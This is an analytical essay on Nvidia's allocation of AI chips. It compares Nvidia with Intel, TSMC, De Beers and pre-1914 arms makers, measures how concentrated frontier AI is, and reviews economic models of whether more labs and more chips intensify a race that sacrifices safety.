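Intel settled with the FTC in March 1999. The terms barred it from using technical information or chip supply to force customers to license patents, but it could still withhold either for legitimate business reasons. The final order (FTC, 1999) presumed that Intel had shared information early enough if a customer got it six months before a chip's release. Orson Swindle, one of the four commissioners who voted, dissented because he was not persuaded that Intel's conduct would have harmed competition. The trade newsletter Microprocessor Report (1999) called the settlement a slap on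 the wrist that left the rules for dominant suppliers as muddled as before. Intel admitted no wrongdoing, so the FTC's detailed account of its conduct remains an allegation.

### Did Intel hold back chips to hurt AMD?

AMD, Intel's main rival in compatible processors, sued Intel in 2005. According to Pinsent Masons' *AMD sues Intel alleging monopoly abuse*, AMD alleged that Compaq's chief executive, Michael Capellas, had told it in 2000 that Intel was withholding server chips because Compaq bought so much from AMD, and that he had "a gun to his head". Some server makers suspect Nvidia of something similar. But AMD's allegation is a rival's account of a conversation, and in a shortage a customer can't easily tell a punishment from an ordinary late delivery.

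The evidence about payments and rebates is much stronger. AMD alleged that Intel paid the Japanese company NEC more than 3 billion yen a quarter to limit its purchases from AMD, and gave other computer makers rebates if they bought nearly everything from Intel. In AMD's example of such a rebate, a computer maker needs 100 processors, which both companies sell for $100 each, and has to buy at least 60 from Intel. Intel offers 10 percent off every unit if the customer buys 90. Sixty processors cost $6,000 without the rebate and 90 cost $8,100 with it, so the extra 30 cost only $2,100. AMD would have to sell those 30 for $70 each to match Intel's discounted price of $90.

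AMD also argued that Intel wanted to keep it too small to supply a large computer maker, so that customers would always need and fear Intel. Intel replied that AMD had itself to blame and was known as an unreliable supplier (Needle, 2005, *Intel Comes Out Swinging in Response to AMD*). Both could be right, because a company that can't win large customers has trouble paying for new factories, and without them it can't promise large deliveries.

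The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009. The courts later annulled its findings on rebates but upheld a narrower finding that Intel had restricted HP, Acer and Lenovo in selling computers with AMD processors. The restrictions obliged the companies to delay, limit or stop selling these computers, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Court Reduces Intel's Fine for Naked Restrictions in CPU Market*. In December 2025 the General Court set the fine at €237 million, partly because the restrictions covered relatively few computers, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Microprocessors market* (2025). In the United States, a second FTC case ended with a settlement in August 2010. The Register's *FTC settles Intel lawsuit to 'help consumers'* (2010) reported that AMD welcomed the settlement's limits on all-or-nothing discounts. By then Intel had held 75 to 85 percent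 of unit sales for a decade, based on figures in the FTC (2009) complaint.

### TSMC in the shortage of 2020–22

TSMC makes chips for companies that compete fiercely with one another, including AMD, Nvidia and Apple. In 2021 it had more than half of the market for made-to-order chips and, by some estimates, over 90 percent of the most advanced ones. "We do not compete with our customers," its chairman, Mark Liu, told TIME that year. Apple had moved its chip production to TSMC from Samsung after Samsung began selling phones that competed with the iPhone. AMD's processors became much stronger competitors after AMD moved production of its main designs to TSMC in 2019.

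Carmakers cut their chip orders early in the pandemic and then wanted them back. According to Caixin's *U.S.-China Tensions Worsen Chip Crunch, TSMC Chairman Says* (2021), TSMC chairman Mark Liu said that other companies were stockpiling because they feared the US-China trade conflict, and that some had placed double orders. Factories were receiving more chips than they were shipping in finished products, so Liu concluded that someone was hoarding. He had his staff compare several kinds of data to identify which customers needed chips and which were stockpiling, and TSMC then delayed orders from valued clients whose need seemed less urgent.

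This rule differs from a queue because a customer that ordered early could still have to wait. It also requires information that TSMC didn't readily have. When carmakers blamed TSMC, Liu answered that each of them was "my customer's customer's customer". In January 2021 TSMC began producing extra chips for them, and that spring Liu expected to meet their minimum needs by the end of June, according to Blanchard (2021). The cars would take longer because the chips needed seven or eight months to pass through the supply chain. The industry was still on course to build 3.9 million fewer cars in 2021 than the year before.

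Liu said TSMC was doing what was best for the industry. TSMC also had a commercial reason to look for hoarders, because customers with full warehouses stop ordering. Many did so from 2022, when the shortage turned into a surplus, and TSMC's revenue fell in 2023. Nobody outside the company can judge how fair its decisions were because, as PC Gamer pointed out, Liu did not say who had been stockpiling or who had lost supply. The magazine doubted that TSMC would have made Apple wait to supply a carmaker.

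### The arms makers before 1914

The companies that armed Europe before the First World War also sold to rivals, but they had little reason to ration anyone because they had more capacity than orders. Vickers in Britain, Krupp in Germany, Schneider in France and Škoda in Austria needed exports to keep their factories fully busy (Stevenson, 2016, *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*). They sold to most governments that could pay or borrow.

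Basil Zaharoff, who sold arms for Vickers for about 30 years, became notorious for supplying both sides of conflicts that he had supposedly stirred up. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Mysterious Mr. Zedzed* tries to separate the record from the legend. The best-known story is partly true. His earlier employer, the Swedish firm Nordenfelt, sold a steam-powered submarine to Greece, two to Turkey and then a more modern one to Russia. The boats were dangerously unstable under water. Zaharoff was closely involved in at least two of the deals, but some accounts credit him with sales to Greece when he was in the United States. Official records show that in 1912 he helped pass 100,000 roubles to officers in Russia's naval ministry to win contracts for a shipbuilding group in which Vickers had an interest. The claim that he made $1.2 billion from the First World War looks like legend, because he left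 £193,103 in his will.

Vickers also made shell fuzes on which it owed Krupp royalties. After the war, Krupp demanded more than £300,000 for the period from August 1914 to September 1917, according to *Vickers and Krupp* (2014) by Arming All Sides, a campaign site that cites its sources. The debt arose from a licence that the war had interrupted, so it is poor evidence that the two companies worked together while their countries fought.

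In 1921 a League of Nations commission listed the complaints against private arms firms, including that they had caused wars, bribed foreign officials and formed rings to overcharge their own governments. The historian Jonathan Grant, in *Between Depression and Disarmament*, thinks the general charges of bribery, corruption and a desire to keep factories working may well be right, but that the specific stories were often inaccurate or unsupported.

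According to Stevenson, governments rather than arms sellers largely drove the arms race between the great powers' armies. The six powers' military spending rose by about 50 percent between 1908 and 1913, and army spending accounted for most of the increase. The continental powers were competing mainly in trained soldiers, and equipment probably took less than a quarter of their army budgets. Russia reorganised its army in 1910 so that it could mobilise faster, Germany and Austria-Hungary passed new army laws in 1912, and further laws followed in Germany, France and Russia. Governments were reacting to one another and to a series of diplomatic crises, and Stevenson judges that business lobbyists were too weak to force up production on their own.

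The sellers had more to gain at sea, since a naval race consists largely of buying ships and guns. Before Britain's naval scare of 1909, an arms manufacturer named Mulliner told the authorities that Krupp was greatly expanding its production of naval guns, according to Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*. A supplier hoping for orders was telling one side what the other was building. His warning was probably influential because many people in Britain already feared the German navy.

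Grant found in an earlier book, *Rulers, Guns, and Money*, that domestic politics did more than foreign salesmen to explain what smaller countries bought. Engel's review of the book quotes this conclusion and notes that Grant leaves open whether arms merchants cause wars. On this evidence, the sellers mostly supplied an arms race that governments had started, and sometimes made it faster or more wasteful.

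### Which comparisons with Nvidia hold?

| Supplier | Did it compete with its buyers? | Could buyers go elsewhere? | Was the rule public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Beers | Hardly | For about a fifth of world supply, later over half | Written criteria from 2001 |
| Intel | With those that also made processors | Partly, to AMD | No |
| TSMC | No | Rarely, for the most advanced chips | Only in outline |
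| Arms makers | Only with state arsenals | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | With those that also design accelerators | Large buyers partly, small ones hardly | Yes, but outsiders can't check it |

Of the earlier suppliers, Intel is the most like Nvidia in how it competed with its customers. Google and Amazon buy Nvidia's chips while making their own, as Digital did with Intel's. Digital's experience suggests that making its own chip gives a company little protection if its customers still want the dominant one. But Digital bought only about 1 percent of Intel's output by value, whereas a customer the size of Amazon could do Nvidia real damage by leaving. None of the evidence about Nvidia's deliveries is as specific as the FTC's allegations against Intel.

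The Intel case also shows that any test based on the order book can miss harm to customers. Intel could hurt a customer without delaying its chips, by withholding information the customer needed to prepare. Huang has said that American labs hear about Nvidia's new products first. An investigator would therefore need to know when each customer received specifications and samples, as well as when it ordered.

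Like De Beers, Nvidia sells below the market price to customers who value their place in line. Huang's published rule gives Nvidia less freedom to drop a customer than De Beers had, but there is no equivalent of the diamond ombudsman to check whether Nvidia follows it. Both companies also tied up supply that rivals might have used. De Beers bought other producers' diamonds and held stones back to support the price, while Nvidia reserves memory and manufacturing capacity so it can sell more chips. AMD's old complaint about being kept small could still apply to any chip designer that can't get capacity.

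TSMC's rationing is a better guide to how Nvidia might ration chips than to why it would. Nvidia's readiness check is a simple version of what Liu's staff did, and customers have to take both on trust. TSMC was easier to trust because it held no large stakes in the companies it was choosing between, whereas Nvidia part-owns several of its customers and has guaranteed the obligations of others.

Among the earlier suppliers, the arms makers came closest to Nvidia in how they financed customers. In October 1918 Zaharoff advised Vickers to join with banks in offering Eastern Europe's new states their first public loan, "out of which we will of course be paid" for the weapons those states ordered. Nvidia's guarantees likewise help customers borrow money they then spend on its chips, though Nvidia takes on more of the risk.

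The comparison is weaker when it comes to the pace of a race, which Nvidia can affect more than Vickers could. Soldiers mattered more than equipment to the armies of 1914, and governments that couldn't buy from one firm could turn to another or to their own arsenals, so Vickers could not have stopped the continental armies from growing by refusing to sell. Accelerators are one of a frontier lab's largest costs, and few companies can supply them in quantity, so Nvidia could slow down any lab that has no other source of chips.

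## Does spreading chips make frontier AI less concentrated?

If ten cloud companies each owned a tenth of the world's accelerators and rented all of them to the same lab, ownership would be spread out but one lab would have a monopoly on use. The Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the percentage shares, would be 1,000 for ownership and 10,000 for use.

Frontier AI can be concentrated in chip ownership, chip use, capability (how far the best models are ahead of the rest) or revenue. Concentration can rise in one of these while falling in another, and Nvidia's allocation directly affects only chip ownership.

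### Who owns the chips

The most detailed public estimates of who owns AI chips come from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned the most computing power at the end of 2025, equal to about 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, or a quarter of the world total. It also estimates that the five big hyperscalers together owned 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or those they rent abroad.

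Ownership therefore became more concentrated in the same years that Nvidia was backing neoclouds. Nvidia does not control Google's TPUs, which make up about a fifth of the world's computing power. Excluding TPUs, the five companies' share would be about 64 percent. But Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's sales also grew between 2024 and 2025, though it fell slightly at the end of that period.

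Epoch estimates how many chips were sold from chip makers' revenue and estimated prices. It then divides Nvidia's chips among owners using Nvidia's statements about its customers, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. It converts every chip into H100s by comparing the peak number of simple operations per second, which ignores differences in memory and software. Epoch repeats the calculation with a range of plausible inputs to get a range of estimates, such as 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100s for Google's TPUs. The five companies' combined share is more certain than the split among them, because Nvidia has repeatedly said that large cloud companies provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch counts some chips before they are running, since Nvidia often books a sale when it delivers chips to a server maker.

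### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on, while Google and Meta own far more than their frontier labs use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimated use separately for five American developers.

| Lab, December 2025 | Computing power in use (thousands of H100s) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 |
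| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 |
| SpaceX (formerly xAI) | 615 | 551–700 |

The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because neither company says how it divides its chips between its lab and its other businesses. The five labs' total is about 6.1 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the total computing power in operation at the time at around 16 million H100s, so the labs were using about 38% of it. The rest was used for things like recommendation systems, open models and smaller developers' work.

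The leading labs' share of the world's AI computing power is probably rising. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if two labs with a combined share of 20 percent kept growing that much faster than the total, they would have about 80 percent within five years. That is a long projection from little data, but recent spending also suggests that the share is rising. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

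### One scale for the whole industry

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the Herfindahl index to compare concentration across the layers of the AI industry. American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

| Layer | Largest share | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
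|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Most advanced lithography | 100% | about 10,000 | 1 |

Akimitsu gives no concentration index for accelerators, but puts one firm's share, evidently Nvidia's, at 86 percent. That share alone would add almost 7,400 points to the index. The study concludes that public debate about competition in AI focuses on models, the least concentrated layer.

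The figure for models, 1,150, is the weakest in the table. It comes from a single day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many companies' models. People who want to switch between models are the most likely to use it, and its traffic excludes ChatGPT, Claude subscriptions and companies that buy directly from a lab. Chinese models had about 66 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in July 2026, yet China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, by Epoch's count. These figures may both be right, since cheap models can have a lot of traffic and little revenue, but 1,150 is a poor guide to how revenue is divided. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic earned equal amounts, these eight companies would score over 4,000 on revenue. Adding Google and the other large American companies would lower that score.

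The cloud figure covers all cloud infrastructure, not only AI chips. For the five labs in Epoch's table, the concentration index for computing power in use is about 2,220. Five equal labs would score 2,000, so most of that score comes from Epoch's choice to cover only five.

A time lag is a better measure here, because capability doesn't divide into shares. In the first half of 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months in October. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so Chinese companies are only months behind, even though China has about 5 percent of the world's computing power. Capability is much less concentrated than chips or revenue, and Nvidia's allocation can't be the main reason, because Chinese companies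 have so few chips.

### Where neocloud capacity ends up

CoreWeave discloses more about its customers than most neoclouds do. Fortune (2025) reported that two customers accounted for 77 percent of its revenue in 2024. Microsoft alone accounted for 67 percent in 2025, according to Bakshi Finance's *CoreWeave, Inc* (2026). CoreWeave told investors that its largest customer's share fell from 72 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 45 percent in the first quarter of 2026, when the second largest had 20 percent. It named neither customer, but the largest is presumably still Microsoft.

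The concentration of CoreWeave's customer base, measured by the Herfindahl index, fell from more than 5,100 to between 2,400 and 2,800 in a year. Its backlog of signed contracts also became less concentrated. No customer made up more than 35 percent of the backlog at the end of 2025, compared with 85 percent at the start of the year, according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*.

But CoreWeave's new customers include companies already at the frontier. By the autumn of 2025, OpenAI had committed up to $22.4 billion and Meta up to $14.2 billion, according to a company release on Business Wire. Together, these commitments equal about two thirds of CoreWeave's backlog at the time. Microsoft also rents some of its neocloud capacity to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so a chip that Nvidia sells to a neocloud can still reach a frontier lab through a hyperscaler. CoreWeave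 has become less dependent on Microsoft, which helps both CoreWeave and Nvidia, but that hasn't necessarily put more labs at the frontier.

Smaller developers get some of the chips. CoreWeave lists among its customers Cognition, which makes a coding agent, Runway, which generates video, and Periodic Labs, which applies AI to scientific research. In early 2026, customers that each accounted for less than 10 percent of CoreWeave's revenue together provided 35 percent of it. CoreWeave was running about 1 gigawatt then, so if their share of capacity matched their share of revenue, these customers had around 350 megawatts. That is more than OpenAI had at the end of 2023, but it was divided among many companies, and some of them may be large labs whose contracts had barely started.

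### SpaceX rents chips to its rivals

In May and June 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent chips to two companies that compete with its own lab.

| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Most or all of the Colossus 1 data centre, and part of Colossus 2 | About 110,000 Nvidia GPUs |
| Monthly payment | $1.25 billion | $920 million from October 2026 |
| Length | Initial commitment of six months | To June 2029, but Google can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027 |

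Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026) gives the details of Google's deal, and Kowalski's *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (2026) covers its right to leave. Google is paying about $11.50 per GPU per hour. It could also have cancelled if SpaceX had failed to provide the chips by the end of September, with a month's grace, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026).

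SpaceX had chips to spare partly because it couldn't make good use of them. It had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it connected Colossus 1 to its other data centres, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026) adds that xAI had lost many of its researchers, and that its team for pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, had shrunk from more than 20 people to fewer than five in a year.

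The Anthropic deal moved computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s from SpaceX, the smallest of the five labs, to Anthropic. With Epoch's figures for December 2025, this would cut SpaceX's use to 315,000 and raise Anthropic's to 1.49 million, increasing the index for the five labs from about 2,220 to 2,360. The actual change depends on what each lab has added since, and SpaceX plans to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million. Google's deal is harder to include because Google said the deal would help meet demand for its cloud, so outside customers may be using many of those chips.

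The two deals are good evidence that the first sale of a chip doesn't determine who uses it. Anthropic could rent chips from SpaceX, a rival, because it could pay more for them than they were worth to SpaceX's own lab. If chips always changed hands this easily, Nvidia's choice of customers would have little effect on which labs got computing power.

The first sale still affects who makes money from the chips and who keeps some control over them. SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). It can spend some of that money on its own lab. Musk has called the Anthropic arrangement short-term and said SpaceX might take the capacity back, so a lab that rents from a rival has to plan for losing access.

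### The case that spreading matters

Hyperscalers own 71 percent of the world's computing power and Chinese companies own 5 percent, according to Epoch. That leaves about 24 percent with neoclouds, SpaceX and everyone else, and most of those chips are Nvidia's. The Herfindahl index for ownership is now at least about 1,150. By a rough estimate, it would be over 2,000 if the five hyperscalers had also bought that 24 percent, in proportion to what they already own. Nvidia's sales to other buyers may therefore be keeping the ownership of AI chips below the level that American agencies call highly concentrated.

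That matters to a lab even if it rents most of its chips from hyperscalers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all develop their own models, and a lab that could rent only from them would depend on its competitors for its largest input. In April 2026 Anthropic, whose suppliers had mainly been Amazon and Google, added CoreWeave.

xAI is the best example of a new entrant. It was founded in 2023 and, by the end of 2025, was the only leading independent lab that owned most of its computing power, nearly all of it from Nvidia chips. If Nvidia had sold only to hyperscalers, xAI would have had to rent from them. Although xAI later ran into trouble, access to chips let it build one of the world's largest clusters within about two years. When Anthropic ran short of computing power in 2026, it found a large block of capacity owned by a company outside the big five.

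Timing also matters because rentals take time to arrange. A lab that gets its chips six months late may eventually find another supplier, but not soon enough to avoid the six-month delay.

### The case that capital, talent and power decide

Neoclouds also allocate chips, and they are more willing than Nvidia to allocate them by price. Futurum Group's *CoreWeave Q2 FY 2026* reports that CoreWeave raised its prices by about 25 percent in July 2026 and had several customers waiting for each GPU it switched on. This demand left CoreWeave freer to choose among customers. Its customers also help pay for construction. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that they advanced it $2.1 billion in the third quarter, more than its operations brought in. A start-up can't easily match a large lab on price or prepayment, so even a neocloud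 that owes its growth to Nvidia has good reason to prefer labs that are already rich.

Labs that succeed with customers seem to find it easier to raise money. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's plans that a lack of financing is unlikely to stop the leading labs from growing in the near future. It is more likely to limit a lab without such revenue.

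Talent may be the scarcest input, and the recent records of Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic would be surprising if chips mattered most. Meta's lab had almost as much computing power as Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet Epoch still described Meta as trying to catch up in the spring. SpaceX had chips that its own researchers could not fully use. Anthropic became a leading lab with less computing power than OpenAI.

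Electricity limits all of Nvidia's customers. Akimitsu reports that a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two in 2008. On this view, Nvidia can pass over customers whose sites aren't ready, so its allocation mostly follows decisions that utilities and developers made years earlier.

The second case better explains which labs reach the frontier, and the first better explains whom they depend on once they are there. Nvidia's control over the total supply of computing power is also weakening. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, shipped chips with as much computing power as 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

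### A comparison that could separate them

Comparing labs that got chips with labs that didn't can't show whether spreading chips makes frontier AI less concentrated, because the labs that got them also had more money, better researchers or a finished data center. A useful comparison needs delivery delays that have nothing to do with the customer.

Nvidia's GB200 racks may provide a way to test whether it matters which clouds Nvidia sells to first. Some of the hyperscalers' orders were delayed or cancelled because the racks overheated. A researcher could match developers whose cloud was waiting for those racks with developers of similar size and funding whose cloud was not, then compare the two groups before the delay and a year after it. The first sale matters little if the delayed developers rented elsewhere and their models kept pace, but a lot if they fell behind despite having the money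 to rent. In that case, the researcher could use the rent they paid in the meantime to measure how much it matters. There are too few frontier labs for this comparison, so the study would have to follow the hundreds of smaller companies that rent from clouds, and the clouds would have to share their records.

Falling rental prices for AI chips offer a rougher test that needs no private data. If a chip shortage has been keeping new labs away from the frontier, lower prices should bring some of them closer within a year or so. If the main limits are capital, talent and electricity, the same few labs will rent most of the chips that become available. Higher financing costs may be partly causing the fall in prices, though, and would also hold back new labs even as chips became easier to get.

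## Does a wide spread of chips intensify the race among labs?

Even if chips alone don't decide which labs reach the frontier, a wider spread of chips could change how hard those labs compete. Economists study this kind of rivalry with a model called a contest. Several labs compete for a prize worth V, such as the profits of market leadership, and each lab's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's effort. If a lab puts in effort x at a cost of 1 per unit, and all the labs together put in X, it expects to earn

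V · x/X − x.

Each lab increases its spending until another dollar would add no more than a dollar to its expected winnings. With n equal labs competing for a prize worth V, each spends V(n − 1)/n², for a total of V(n − 1)/n. Going from two labs to five lowers each lab's spending from 0.25V to 0.16V but raises the total from half the prize to four fifths of it.

Two labs spend less on the race when they are unequal than when they are equal. Suppose chips cost 1 each, and one lab needs three chips to do what the other does with one, so their unit costs are 3 and 1. The stronger lab wins three times out of four. Each lab spends 0.1875V, for a total of 0.375V, compared with 0.50V when they were equal. The weaker lab holds back because effort is expensive for it, which lets the stronger lab spend less too.

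A company that sells the effort therefore earns more from many labs than from few, and more from equal labs than from unequal ones. In the example, it would gain 0.125V by helping the weaker lab become as efficient as its rival. This may be another reason for Nvidia to finance labs that are behind, although most of its guarantees benefit OpenAI, which is not the weakest lab.

### When the number of chips is fixed

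The contest model assumes that labs can buy as much effort as they want. If the supplier has a fixed number of chips, extra labs can change the price of the chips and who gets them, but they can't raise total computing power.

Suppose the prize is worth 1,000 and there are 100 chips. Two equal labs would bid the price up to 5 a chip, and five would bid it up to 8, but all 100 chips are used in both cases. If the supplier instead fixes the price at 4, two labs want 125 chips and five want 200, so more competition only increases unmet demand. The supplier still sells 100 chips and earns 400. Nvidia therefore gains little from a more intense contest while it is short of chips and holds its price down.

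Even when the supply of chips is limited, the frontier labs can increase their total computing power, because much of the world's AI computing power is still outside those labs. A fiercer race could draw chips away from other users. High demand also encourages Nvidia and its suppliers to build more capacity, so a wider spread of chips today could lead to more computing power in a few years.

Labs can change how they use their existing chips much sooner. A chip that is training a more capable model can't be used for safety research or testing at the same time, and most models of AI racing are about this choice.

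### Do more labs mean less safety?

The model that best fits a fixed supply of chips is in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In it, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe. When more firms split the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. If the model is right, Nvidia could intensify the race by spreading the same number of chips among more labs.

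Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on safety depends on how many firms there are. With few firms, each may use the extra resources both to do more safety work and to move faster, according to an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. The firms then keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe that another firm caused. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar trap for two players.

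Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the effect of adding labs. The setting is a period when AI systems do more and more AI research themselves. Each lab sets aside 5 percent of its computing power for safety and divides the rest between customers and research into greater capability. It will accept another month of delay only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard, roughly the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe, by at least

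N · r + κ · (N − 1) · π.

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. Each extra lab raises this hurdle because the other labs' research then accounts for more of the total danger, so one lab protects itself less by slowing down. It raises the hurdle further by adding a rival whose share of the prize that lab could win.

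| Labs | Hazard reduction needed for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

These numbers come from an assumed scenario and aren't forecasts. Gan supposes that three labs devote half their computing power to capability research and face a 75 percent risk, then works out what two or four labs would do. If arriving early improved a lab's odds only half as much, three labs would devote 8 percent of their computing power to capability research. Each additional lab also brings its own chips, so the table combines the effect of more rivals with that of more computing power. The result is weaker if each lab adds a fixed amount of danger. Labs may then devote less to capability research as others join, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan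 calculated, which go up to five labs.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, has the opposite result. In its model, each lab decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe. The risk depends only on the most reckless lab's choice, so adding a lab does not in itself increase the danger. A lab's gain from being slightly more reckless than the others is proportional to (N − 1)/N², the same fraction as each lab's spending in the contest. The risk is therefore highest with two competing labs, where the fraction is 0.25. With five labs it falls to 0.16, because one lab's small advantage is less likely to decide a crowded contest.

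This depends on labs fearing a catastrophe more than they want to win. Polborn's equilibrium condition implies that three labs are more reckless than two if a lab's gain from winning, compared with surviving without winning, is larger than its loss from a catastrophe.

The models differ most in whether they treat each lab as a separate source of danger. If the danger is that thieves steal a powerful AI system, or that a lab carelessly loses control of one, ten labs have more chances to fail than two. If a certain level of capability is dangerous no matter who builds it, the most reckless lab matters more than the number of labs.

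### What labs know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, which also takes into account what the labs know. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster. The enmity e is how much the teams dislike losing to one another.

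The table uses the paper's formulas with e = 0.5. When μ is 1, a team can gain as much by abandoning safety as by going from the lowest capability to the highest. When μ is 5, capability matters much more than neglecting safety.

| Probability of disaster | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
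| Teams know only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Teams know everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Adding teams to the race usually makes a disaster more likely. The exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case, only teams that know they are weak take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

When everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level to its lead over the second team divided by e. With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8, while a lead of 0.1 gives only 0.2. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting corners and overtaking it. The lead tends to shrink as the number of teams grows, and a supplier could also shrink it by giving the strongest labs similar numbers of chips.

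Frontier labs are probably closest to this last case, because they announce their largest chip deals and outsiders constantly test their models. Their leads are also short. The OECD found that the number of developers offering the best combinations of price and quality rose from two to eight in three years, and that a developer usually stayed among them for only a few months. However, the race in the model is won only once, and a lab that expects to retake the lead with its next release has less reason to gamble on the current one.

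### When a laggard is more dangerous than an equal

A narrow lead can be safer if labs can wait until they understand a technology better. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled this in *Safety Not Guaranteed* for two states racing to deploy a military technology. Each state gradually learns more, and at the highest level of knowledge the technology is completely safe. Until then, each state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better.

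In one of the paper's examples, a state that is behind has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster if it deploys its best technology. After catching up, it could deploy something equally powerful with a 1 percent chance. The lagging state takes the larger risk if it badly wants to avoid losing and has a reasonable chance of winning. In that case, helping it catch up reduces the danger. If losing would be tolerable, or its technology is too weak to win, it waits. Helping it then increases the danger, because both states may deploy something imperfect once they are level.

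*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence from people playing a short race game. The amount of risk players took was linked to their position in the race and their opponents' behaviour, although the researchers found these patterns in analyses they hadn't planned. Because the risks fell only on the player who took them, the experiment is better evidence about individual recklessness than about willingness to endanger everyone.

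The theory implies that the size of a supplier's allocations matters as well as the number of recipients. A lab with enough chips to attempt something dangerous, but too few to do it carefully, might become safer with more chips or with none. This is probably a greater concern between hostile countries than between American companies, because a company that falls behind has better options. SpaceX, for example, rented chips to Anthropic and Google when its own lab fell behind.

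### Cheaper chips and the cost of safety

Nvidia's financing works somewhat like a discount for the labs that receive it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied what such discounts do to safety. A lab buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. With Xₚ units for performance and Xₛ for safety, it gets

p = B · Xₚ^β and s = A · Xₛ^α · p^(−θ),

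where p is performance and s is the odds that the lab avoids causing a disaster. A and B measure how productive the lab is. The exponents α and β describe how quickly extra computing power improves safety and performance. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

Doubling both Xₚ and Xₛ multiplies s, the odds of avoiding disaster, by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, the odds fall by 29 percent. If θ is 0.5, they rise by 19 percent. Jensen and colleagues found that when two labs are identical, more expensive computing power makes them safer exactly when θ is greater than α/β. Whether Nvidia makes AI safer by raising its prices therefore depends on θ, which is very hard to measure.

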